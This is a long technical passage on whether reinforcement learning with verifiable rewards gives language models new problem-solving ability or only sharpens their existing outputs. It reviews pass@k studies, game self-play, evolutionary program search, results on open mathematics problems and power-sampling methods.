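The paper sorts problems by how often a model solves them in 128 samples. Problems with no successes form the "null set". Their true success rate is probably below 0.023, since zero successes in n tries gives an approximate 95% upper bound of 3/n. Problems with a success rate of at least 0.125 form the "feasible set", because eight tries then produce one success on average. In the paper's example, raising step reliability from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the success rate on a five-step problem from 0.0024 to 0.168, which moves the problem from the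 null set to the feasible set.

To test the idea, the researchers wrote problems in four algebraic systems with unfamiliar notation. In one of them, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6, numbers are in base 7, and each element is a move forward or back. FWD(ad) combined with BACK(ef) means 3 − 33 = −30, so the answer is BACK(ec). The researchers trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families for 100 steps of RLVR on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

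After training, 22.6% of the problems in the null set had moved to the feasible set, where their average success rate was 0.60. The models' accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of their accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The loop had never rewarded a multi-step answer, so these results are good evidence that practice on short problems can make longer ones solvable.

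The result is weaker evidence that the model couldn't solve the longer problems before training. A model with the success rate in the paper's example, 0.0024, would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 91% chance in 1,000, so some of the 22.6% might have appeared with more sampling. The average reward on the single-step training problems also started near zero, and the grading required an exact match with the expected answer, so part of the gain may have come from learning the notation or the answer format.

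The step model is also limited by its assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. A model that notices a mistake and goes back will do better than the product predicts, and one that misreads the question may get every step wrong. The test problems specify which operations to carry out, whereas much of the difficulty of a hard proof is in choosing the steps. Controlled experiments on combining skills examine this more directly. The improvement was also uneven, since the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously mastered, which the paper attributes to training that maximises average reward.

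### Games learned from random play

The clearest examples of a loop creating ability come from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, learned Go without training on human games, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Each began with a randomly initialised network and the rules of the game, and became stronger than the best earlier programs.

In each position, the network gives a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to look ahead through many continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of who will win toward the actual result. The improved network then guides a stronger search in the next game.

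Search finds the better moves first, and training then stores them in the weights. The finished network plays well even without looking ahead, so much of the new ability is in the weights. Search still makes it considerably stronger. The base model couldn't do this in practice. If one legal move in ten were good enough, a random player would have a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of choosing well a hundred times in a row.

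The main objection is that games are unusually easy to learn this way. A program can score a finished game exactly, with almost no computation. A Go player has at most 362 options per move, counting a pass, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Self-play also avoids the problem that success is rare. Two copies of the same player each win about half their games, so each result provides close to one bit of information even when both play at random, and this remains true as both improve.

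A language model with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so it needs pre-training to raise its success rate. After that, much depends on the quality of the check. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's assessment of its own work, and observe that the gains from self-improvement follow the same order. So although AlphaZero shows that a loop can create ability, it is weak evidence of how often language-model loops do, especially where the model has to check its own work.

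### New results from a frozen model

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, have produced previously unknown results without training the language model. The model writes a program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the system puts some of the better programs into later prompts for the model to improve. The novelty is in the search and the programs it accumulates. The model's weights do not change, so this kind of search is not a self-improvement loop in the sense used here.

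AlphaEvolve improved a bound for a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two sets of equal size. Each difference k has a count, which is the number of pairs, one number from each set, that differ by k. The goal is to choose the split that makes the largest count as small as possible. As n grows, that smallest possible value divided by n approaches a constant whose exact value nobody knows. Any valid construction proves an upper bound on the constant, so a program can score candidates exactly. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924.

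### Training during the search

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of search with training. Its system, TTT-Discover, trains an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on the model's own attempts at a single unsolved problem. Training takes 50 steps of 512 attempts each and costs around $500 per problem. The system starts many attempts from earlier solutions, usually good ones but sometimes others.

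The training objective also differs from ordinary RLVR, because the researchers want one excellent solution and don't care about the average. They weight each attempt a by

w(a) = exp(β · R(a)) / average of exp(β · R)

where R is the reward and the average runs over attempts from the same starting point. A larger β concentrates training on the best attempts. At β = 50, for example, an attempt with a reward of 1.1 has about 148 times the weight of one with a reward of 1.0. The system adjusts β as it goes, since a high value makes early training unstable and a low one makes late improvements too faint to learn from.

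On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound to 0.380876. With the same number of attempts, 25,600, the untrained model reached 0.380906. That already beat AlphaEvolve's record, so a previously unknown result was within the untrained model's effective support. On the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower is also better, the untrained model reached only 1.51004, which is worse than the human record of 1.50973, while TTT-Discover beat that record with 1.50287.

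Another experiment separates the effect of search from that of training. The task was to write a fast program, to run on an Nvidia H100 chip, for a matrix operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Each entry is the running time, in microseconds, of the fastest program found.

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 5,352 | 2,061 |
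| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions cut the running time by 61% without any training, and adding training cut it by a further 42%. Training alone cut it by only 1.5%. Only the combination beat the human record. The novelty came partly from the search and partly from changes to the weights, and training helped mainly because the search supplied better solutions to train on.

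The training objective also mattered. When the researchers kept the search but trained on average reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, the fastest program took 1,986 microseconds, barely faster than the best one found with frozen weights. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the weaker versions. A longer search with the frozen model might also have found faster programs, though its best and average rewards had both stopped improving.

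These results don't transfer directly to RLVR. TTT-Discover needs a graded reward, where a slightly faster program scores slightly higher, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave pass-or-fail rewards to future work. The loop can learn from graded scores long before it breaks a record, because every early attempt would have scored zero if the reward were only for beating the human program.

Later systems vary the design. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to write the harness, meaning the instructions and code that organise a search, while a frozen 9-billion-parameter model does the searching. The system reached 0.380919 on the Erdős problem, and the harnesses also worked with stronger models. The learned way of searching is therefore stored in the weights of the model that writes the harness, not the one that writes the solutions. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity bonus, and its programs stayed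 more varied than those of TTT-Discover at every stage shown. This suggests that training on task reward alone can narrow exploration even in systems meant for discovery.

### New mathematics from frontier models

In 2026, the strongest commercial models began solving open problems in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to the field. The results were clearly new outputs, but it is harder to establish whether a self-improvement loop made them possible, because a finished model's abilities come from both pre-training and the reinforcement learning that followed.

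*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It got one attempt per conjecture, without human help, and a budget of $300.

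A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. With further attempts, some on larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, so these results may understate what they can do, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it.

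Nobody had solved these problems, so no model could have copied a complete solution from its training data. But Adamczewski and Bloom caution that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that experts may need time to judge how much of a proof is new. This fits the argument about steps, because a model that can reliably use many known techniques might assemble a proof nobody has written without having learned any technique its base model lacked.

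Isolating the loop's contribution would require testing the same model on the same problems before reinforcement learning. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five finished models and no base model. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't isolate the loop's contribution either, because successive releases may also differ in size and pre-training. Epoch AI writes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results.

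Comparisons between finished models can also depend on which model was tried on a problem first. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten other open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that Sol and Fable had since proved one of those results, the existence of nonsofic groups, through their ordinary chat interfaces. If so, part of Astra's apparent lead came from OpenAI's decision to try those problems with it first.

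Problem 74 on Bloom's list would suit a before-and-after test. The question is whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though each of its finite parts is very close to being two-colourable, however strictly one defines "close". Astra disproved this in all six of its attempts, using three distinct arguments, at a cost of $47 to $271 per attempt. The comparison still lacks its base model's results over hundreds of attempts with the same tools. A model fresh from pre-training may not know how to use those tools, but a little fine-tuning on tool use, with no mathematics in it, could fix that.

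The comparison would also need a base model whose training data ends before the solutions appeared, because a model trained later may have seen them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by late October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

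## Does the trained model solve problems the original could not?

The sharpening view's main prediction is that a base model can match the trained model if given enough attempts. Researchers usually test this by comparing the two models' pass@k on the same problems. The trained model typically leads when k is small, but in many experiments the base model catches up as k grows, and often overtakes it.

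### How the curves cross

Even on a set of just two problems, a trained model can score higher than its base model with one attempt per problem and lower with many. Suppose the base model solves the first problem with probability 0.2 per attempt and the second with probability 0.02, while the trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
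|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The trained model is four times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt, but it falls behind when each model gets nine or more attempts. The trained model's curve is flat because extra attempts don't help it solve the second problem. It is still the better choice for a single answer, even though the base model can solve more problems with enough attempts.

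The average over problems can also hide changes. If we add a third problem that the base model never solves and the trained model solves with probability 0.3, both models have a pass@256 of about 0.67, even though the trained model has lost the ability to solve one problem and gained the ability to solve another. Claims about new ability concern particular problems, so averaged curves alone can't settle them.

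### Base models with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues, April 2025) reported crossing curves in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, the team compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that another group had trained using GRPO. GRPO is a common form of RLVR that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The training used problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples. The team mostly drew 128 samples per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets.

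The trained models led on a single attempt, but the base models passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, known for strong results on the 2024 AIME competition, led by as much as 30 points on a single attempt but also fell behind with more attempts.

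Varied samples help more when k is large, and reinforcement learning usually makes a model's samples less varied, so the base model might do better at large k for that reason alone. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model, so lower variety explains only part of the gap.

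They also ran their own training on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and measured the model at several points. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
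| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. After that, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came from a stage of training that improved accuracy on new problems only slightly.

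The base model doesn't always overtake the trained ones, even in this team's results. Models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all finished slightly ahead at k = 256 on MATH500, scoring between 96.4% and 97.4%, compared with 96.2% for the base model. One percentage point is five problems, so these leads mean little, but they don't fit the claim that base models always end up ahead. The effect of a KL penalty is also unsettled. Adding a small one left pass@1 about the same and lowered pass@128 considerably, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty preserved coverage.

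At large k, a model could reach a right answer by luck despite bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base and trained models had each solved 25 such problems on GSM8K. At least one chain of reasoning was sound for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. For AIME24, the team first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six hard problems it had solved, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. The GSM8K check is fairly convincing, but the AIME24 check covers so few problems that it can only show that some of the base model's rare successes are real.

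The team then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME24 problems, the base model's perplexity was about the same for the trained model's answers as for its own more predictable answers. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model's output distribution.

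Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If five of those tokens had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would rise only to 1.15, but the whole answer would become about 600 trillion times less likely. So a solution can have a similar perplexity even if the base model would practically never write it.

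The comparison with distillation is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Its pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, was clearly higher than the base model's at every k. A network of this size can therefore solve more problems than the base model does, and pass@k can detect the difference. But the distilled model learned from another system's solutions, while the only feedback in RLVR is whether each attempt was correct.

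Wu and colleagues ran a closer comparison by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set, one to imitate the set's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the reinforcement learning version solved 41% and the imitating version 36%. With 256 attempts, the reinforcement learning version solved 55%, the imitating version 67%, and the base model 63%. Reinforcement learning did produce net gains on the two AIME sets, but only of one problem and two problems.

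### Gains and losses, problem by problem

Averages can't show which problems changed, so Wu and colleagues sort every problem into one of four categories. A problem counts as *preservation* if both the base model and the trained model solve it at least once, *expansion* if only the trained model does, *shrinkage* if only the base model does, and *out of support* if neither does. They draw 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics, and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks.

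| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the base model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost about 3.6 problems for each one it gained, and 39 of its 48 gains were outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues call this pattern an "invisible leash", in which training makes existing successes more reliable but the model also loses some solutions it could once reach.

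Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. Suppose two identical models each attempt a problem n times, and each attempt has a 1 in n chance of success. Each model has about a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once, so there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them solves it and the table shows a gain or a loss. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so comparing the two totals is a useful check. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 16 gains and 23 losses, and 39 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses are far too uneven to be explained by chance.

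The 3.6 to 1 ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many problems the base model had already solved. ProRL's base model solved 2,563 problems and failed on 841. The trained model failed on 6.8% of the problems the base model had solved and solved 5.7% of the others, so the rates of loss and gain were much closer than the counts. In mathematics alone, it gained 9 of a possible 136 problems (6.6%) and lost 62 of 1,411 (4.4%). Some benchmarks had almost no room for gains. In MATH500, for example, the base model had already solved all but two of the 500 problems. The counts are good evidence that training reduced overall coverage, but weaker evidence that it rarely helps a model solve problems it could not solve before, because the benchmarks contain relatively few such problems.

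The losses also grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a modified form of GRPO. On a set of olympiad problems, the model at step 30 could solve 13 that the base model could not, but could no longer solve 22 that the base model could. By the end of training, it had gained only 5 problems and lost 61. On two harder benchmarks, coverage rose above the base model's partway through training and then fell below it. Comparing only the final model with the base model would miss these temporary gains.

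### Problems that stopped looking new

Given more attempts, the base model can solve some problems that only the trained model seemed able to solve. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved 60% of them within four attempts, 91% within sixteen, and all 29 within 64.

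Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved when the base model's greedy answer was wrong, which is a mild test because greedy decoding gives only one answer. With ordinary sampling, the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem. The result doesn't establish whether training can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails hundreds of times, and these grade-school questions were unlikely to include any.

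AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported four AIME24 problems that their trained model solved and its base model failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled the base model further and report on their project's website that it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. They published a correct chain of reasoning for each.

Whether these four solutions count as new depends on how many samples are drawn, since they were outside the base model's effective support at 64 samples and inside it at 5,120. If the base model solved the fourth problem about once in 5,000 attempts, only about one in 600 groups of eight training attempts would include a success, so a loop would rarely have had that solution to reward. The improvement more likely came from practice on other problems, so finding one rare success in the base model doesn't explain how training made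 it common.

Learning the required answer format can also look like learning to solve new problems. Du and colleagues graded another small model strictly, requiring a correct answer inside a particular wrapper as the training reward did, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any form. In a short training run, the strict score rose from 5% to 17.5%, while the lenient score rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the strict gain came from answers the model could already work out but hadn't presented properly. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, so longer training also improved the answers.

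### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, makes the main opposing claim, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. In Wu and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that base models look hard to beat mainly in specialised fields where they were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can achieve much more in other fields.

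ProRL's method is designed to maintain exploration over a long training run. It uses separate limits for upward and downward changes in a token's probability, and it replaces problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail. It also penalises distance from a reference model but periodically resets the reference to a recent version of the trained model. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in each stage of training without permanently keeping it close to its starting point.

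Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues, which applies the problem-by-problem count to ProRL's models. That study found net losses overall, but also the best examples of expansion. These come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that ProRL had used for training. The table gives the share of puzzles solved at least once.

| Task | Attempts | Base model | ProRL-1.5B-v1 |
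|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 1,024 | 41% | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The hard graph-colouring set shows a large gain in reliability on puzzles the base model could already solve. The ProRL model solved all of the 20-vertex puzzles within eight attempts, while the base model left a tenth unsolved after 4,096. Those solutions were new by any practical standard, but the base model's success rate was still rising steeply with more attempts, and it would probably have solved the rest. Boxnet is stronger evidence of new behaviour, because the gap between the two models grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 points at 16,384, with no sign that the base model was catching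 up. On leg counting, the gap narrowed with more attempts.

ProRL had an advantage on these tasks because it had learned the answer formats that Reasoning Gym expects. The base model often wrote fractions, spaces or lists in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker accept more forms, so their results aren't directly comparable with ProRL's original scores. The gap on Boxnet remained after these corrections. Formatting may still account for some of it, because Boxnet answers are lists of key-value pairs that are easy to get slightly wrong.

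Another approach is to give the model a little help on problems from which it learns nothing under ordinary RLVR. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sample the model up to 256 times per problem and record when the first correct answer appears. They pick ten problems that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that are just beyond its reach at 256. A stronger teacher writes structured solutions to these twenty problems, and the model trains on them. The researchers then apply reinforcement learning on a mix of problems the model can and can't yet solve. They run the whole procedure three times, taking new measurements at the start of each round.

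Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning can therefore be part of training without reducing coverage. The result isn't a clean case of self-improvement, because the teacher's solutions supplied outside text as well as verdicts. As in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments with reasoning habits, a small amount of such text may have provided what the loop lacked.

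The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. Two of the three benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models, has little room to improve on the third benchmark, MATH500, where Yue and colleagues measured its pass@256 at 96.2%. Any large average gain for that model has to come from a handful of AIME problems.

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might do better when a model interacts with an environment over many turns, instead of writing one answer and receiving one grade. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, tests such a system. The model answers questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents, and it summarises its history when it grows too long. To start the loop, an agent explores the documents and writes questions with reference answers. Other copies of the agent attempt the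 questions, the model trains on the graded attempts, and the improved agent then writes more training material.

In *KARL*, Databricks trained a search agent on two kinds of task, finding a single item that meets several conditions and writing reports from biomedical papers. The agent also improved on four kinds of search task that were not in the training data, which suggests that it learned something general about searching. The researchers describe the result as going beyond sharpening, but better performance on unfamiliar tasks doesn't show that the base model couldn't have succeeded with more attempts. *KARL*'s main comparisons use up to ten parallel attempts, while the base models in the studies by Yue, Wu and their colleagues often needed hundreds or thousands to match the trained models. The agent also reads documents during each attempt, so part of what looks like new ability may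 be information it has learned to find.

### What a pass@k comparison can decide

Lucky guesses become a serious problem at large k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. On a set of 30 problems, it would solve about 19. Language models don't guess evenly, but a model that spreads its answers widely will get more problems right by accident than one that repeats the same wrong answer. This favours the base model at the values of k where the curves cross.

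Ordinary pass@k counts a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before it, are correct. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, always through faulty reasoning. Its pass@k at 1,024 attempts is 0.64, but its CoT-pass@k is zero. According to Wu and colleagues, RLVR looks better under this measure, with stronger signs that it encourages correct reasoning.

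The stricter measure relies on a judge of the reasoning, whose errors also build up over many samples. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad solution in 1,000 has an 87% chance of accepting at least one of 2,048 bad solutions. Programming problems largely avoid both lucky guesses and judging errors, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same overall pattern on these problems. In one range of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may exaggerate the crossings on AIME.

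Models given the same number of attempts can also use very different amounts of computation. Wu and colleagues measured average answer length on five mathematics benchmarks and found that ProRL's base model generated 10,422 tokens per answer, while ProRL generated 6,479. The base model therefore generated about 60% more text at the same k. A comparison at equal computation would give ProRL more attempts, although these would help little on problems where its curve is already flat. The imbalance can also favour the trained model. DAPO-32B, one of the two strong AIME24 models that Yue and colleagues tested, averaged 6,908 tokens per attempt on that benchmark, while its base model averaged 1,247. The base model still overtook it, despite generating less than a fifth as much text per attempt.

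A model that fails a problem 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, so a run of failures does not show that the rate is zero. The trained model's success rate matters just as much. If it solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts and the base model fails every time, the two may be equally likely to solve it. But if the trained model succeeds 90% of the time and the base model fails all 8,192 attempts, training has made success at least 2,400 times as likely. Under Wu and colleagues' categories, each case counts as one gained problem.

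A pass@k comparison can refute a particular claim of novelty, since one soundly reasoned solution from the base model shows that it could already solve the problem within that number of attempts. The comparison can also put an upper limit on the base model's success rate. It can't show that the base model would fail with any number of attempts, or whether the trained model found a new method for a problem the base model could already solve another way. Yue and colleagues accept some of these limits and argue that the size of the base model's success rate is what matters. Reinforcement learning might find a success that occurs once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, they argue, but is very unlikely to find one that occurs once in ten billion. They also don't rule out a different result with larger models and more training data.

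On existing benchmarks, the base model can already solve most of the problems the trained model solves, though sometimes only after thousands of attempts. There are few exceptions, and the most convincing come from puzzles on which the base model was very weak. Better tests should use such puzzles, because when the base model can already solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, almost none are left to show whether training added new abilities.

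## How much of the gain is reweighting?

The sharpening view also predicts that a better way of sampling from the base model should match the trained model without further training. This is a stricter test than pass@k, where a verifier can pick one success out of hundreds of attempts, because the sampler must produce a single answer using only the base model's own probabilities. The comparison is therefore a better test of likelihood sharpening than of reward reweighting.

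### The power distribution

Most of this work aims at the *power distribution*, which is the optimum for the log-probability reward described earlier, with α = 1 + 1/β:

π_α(y | x) = π_base(y | x)^α / Z

Z is the sum of π_base(y | x)^α over all possible responses. The usual choice in experiments is α = 4.

Lowering the temperature to 1/α gives a different result, as in the earlier example with first tokens X and Y. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. It starts with PLAN (probability 0.4) or GUESS (0.6). After PLAN it answers 4 with probability 0.95, and after GUESS with probability 0.55.

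| Response | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLAN, then 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| PLAN, then 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GUESS, then 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GUESS, then 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Correct in total | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

A low temperature favours the likelier first token, GUESS, while the power distribution favours the likeliest complete response, which begins with PLAN. Ji and colleagues prove that the two differ by exactly one factor. Under the power distribution, the probability of a next token v is proportional to

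π_base(v)^α × ζ(v)

where ζ(v) is the sum, over all ways of continuing after v, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α. It is large when a token leads to a few very likely continuations. Here it is 0.81 after PLAN and 0.13 after GUESS, enough to outweigh the preference for GUESS.

### Matching reinforcement learning without training

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it covers every possible response. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, get around this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make many random changes to a sample and accept or reject each one. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. A program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from that position on. The program then replaces the old version y with the new version y′ with probability

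min{1, [π_base(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [π_base(y)^α · q(y′ | y)]}

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. Z would appear in both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels. If we ignore the q terms, a rewrite half as likely as the original survives one time in 16 at α = 4. After ten such rewrites the model adds another block. With unlimited rewrites the output would follow the power distribution exactly, but even ten per block means generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling does.

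The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single final answer. The RL models are the base models after GRPO training on the MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model | Task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
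| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Karan and Du found that power sampling recovered about 86% of the RL gain on MATH500 for the two Qwen models, without a verifier or any change to the weights. This is probably the best single result for the view that RLVR mostly sharpens a model's existing behaviour. Power sampling's pass@k on MATH500 was also higher than the RL model's for every k above 1, and it matched the base model's at large k.

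The cases where power sampling beat RL are less impressive. The RL models were trained only on mathematics, so the HumanEval rows compare power sampling with models that had no RL training on code. RL on Phi raised its MATH500 score by only 0.6 points and lowered its HumanEval score by 8. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% of power sampling's MATH500 gain over ordinary sampling for one Qwen model and 54% for the other.

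Ji and colleagues replace the rewriting with short trial continuations that estimate ζ, which gives similar or better accuracy about ten times faster. In one of their baselines, a majority vote over 16 ordinary answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% on MATH500, slightly more than the RL model's 78.5%. The vote requires 16 answers per problem, but it recovers the whole gain on this benchmark without aiming at the power distribution.

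Their sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 36.2% to 46.4%, but it raised the score of a version already trained with reinforcement learning (RL) only from 49.2% to 50.2%. We would expect this smaller gain if RL had already done most of the sharpening.

### What the samplers are really doing

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that these samplers don't come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. When they ran Karan and Du's procedure for 400 steps at high α, it got stuck on likely responses and accepted almost only responses that were even more likely. Power-SMC, a faster method, grows many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the highest weights. In a run with 64 partial responses, the final set came from only six distinct beginnings.

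If the samplers are only searching for likely text, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with best-of-N, which draws several low-temperature responses and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. On MATH500, best-of-N matched Power-SMC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (77.0% against 76.9%) but scored about 3 points lower for two other models. A variant that keeps the likeliest partial responses every 64 tokens closed most of that gap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, plain best-of-N scored slightly higher than Power-SMC for all three models. Talwar and colleagues did not compare best-of-N with Karan and Du's sampler, so the case against that sampler rests on its poor convergence.

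They then trained models to match the power distribution directly, by rewarding log-probability under the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was no better than best-of-N on MATH500. For the Qwen base model, training collapsed into very short responses. The true power distribution favours short responses, as does other selection by likelihood. The samplers partly avoid this problem because they never reach that distribution.

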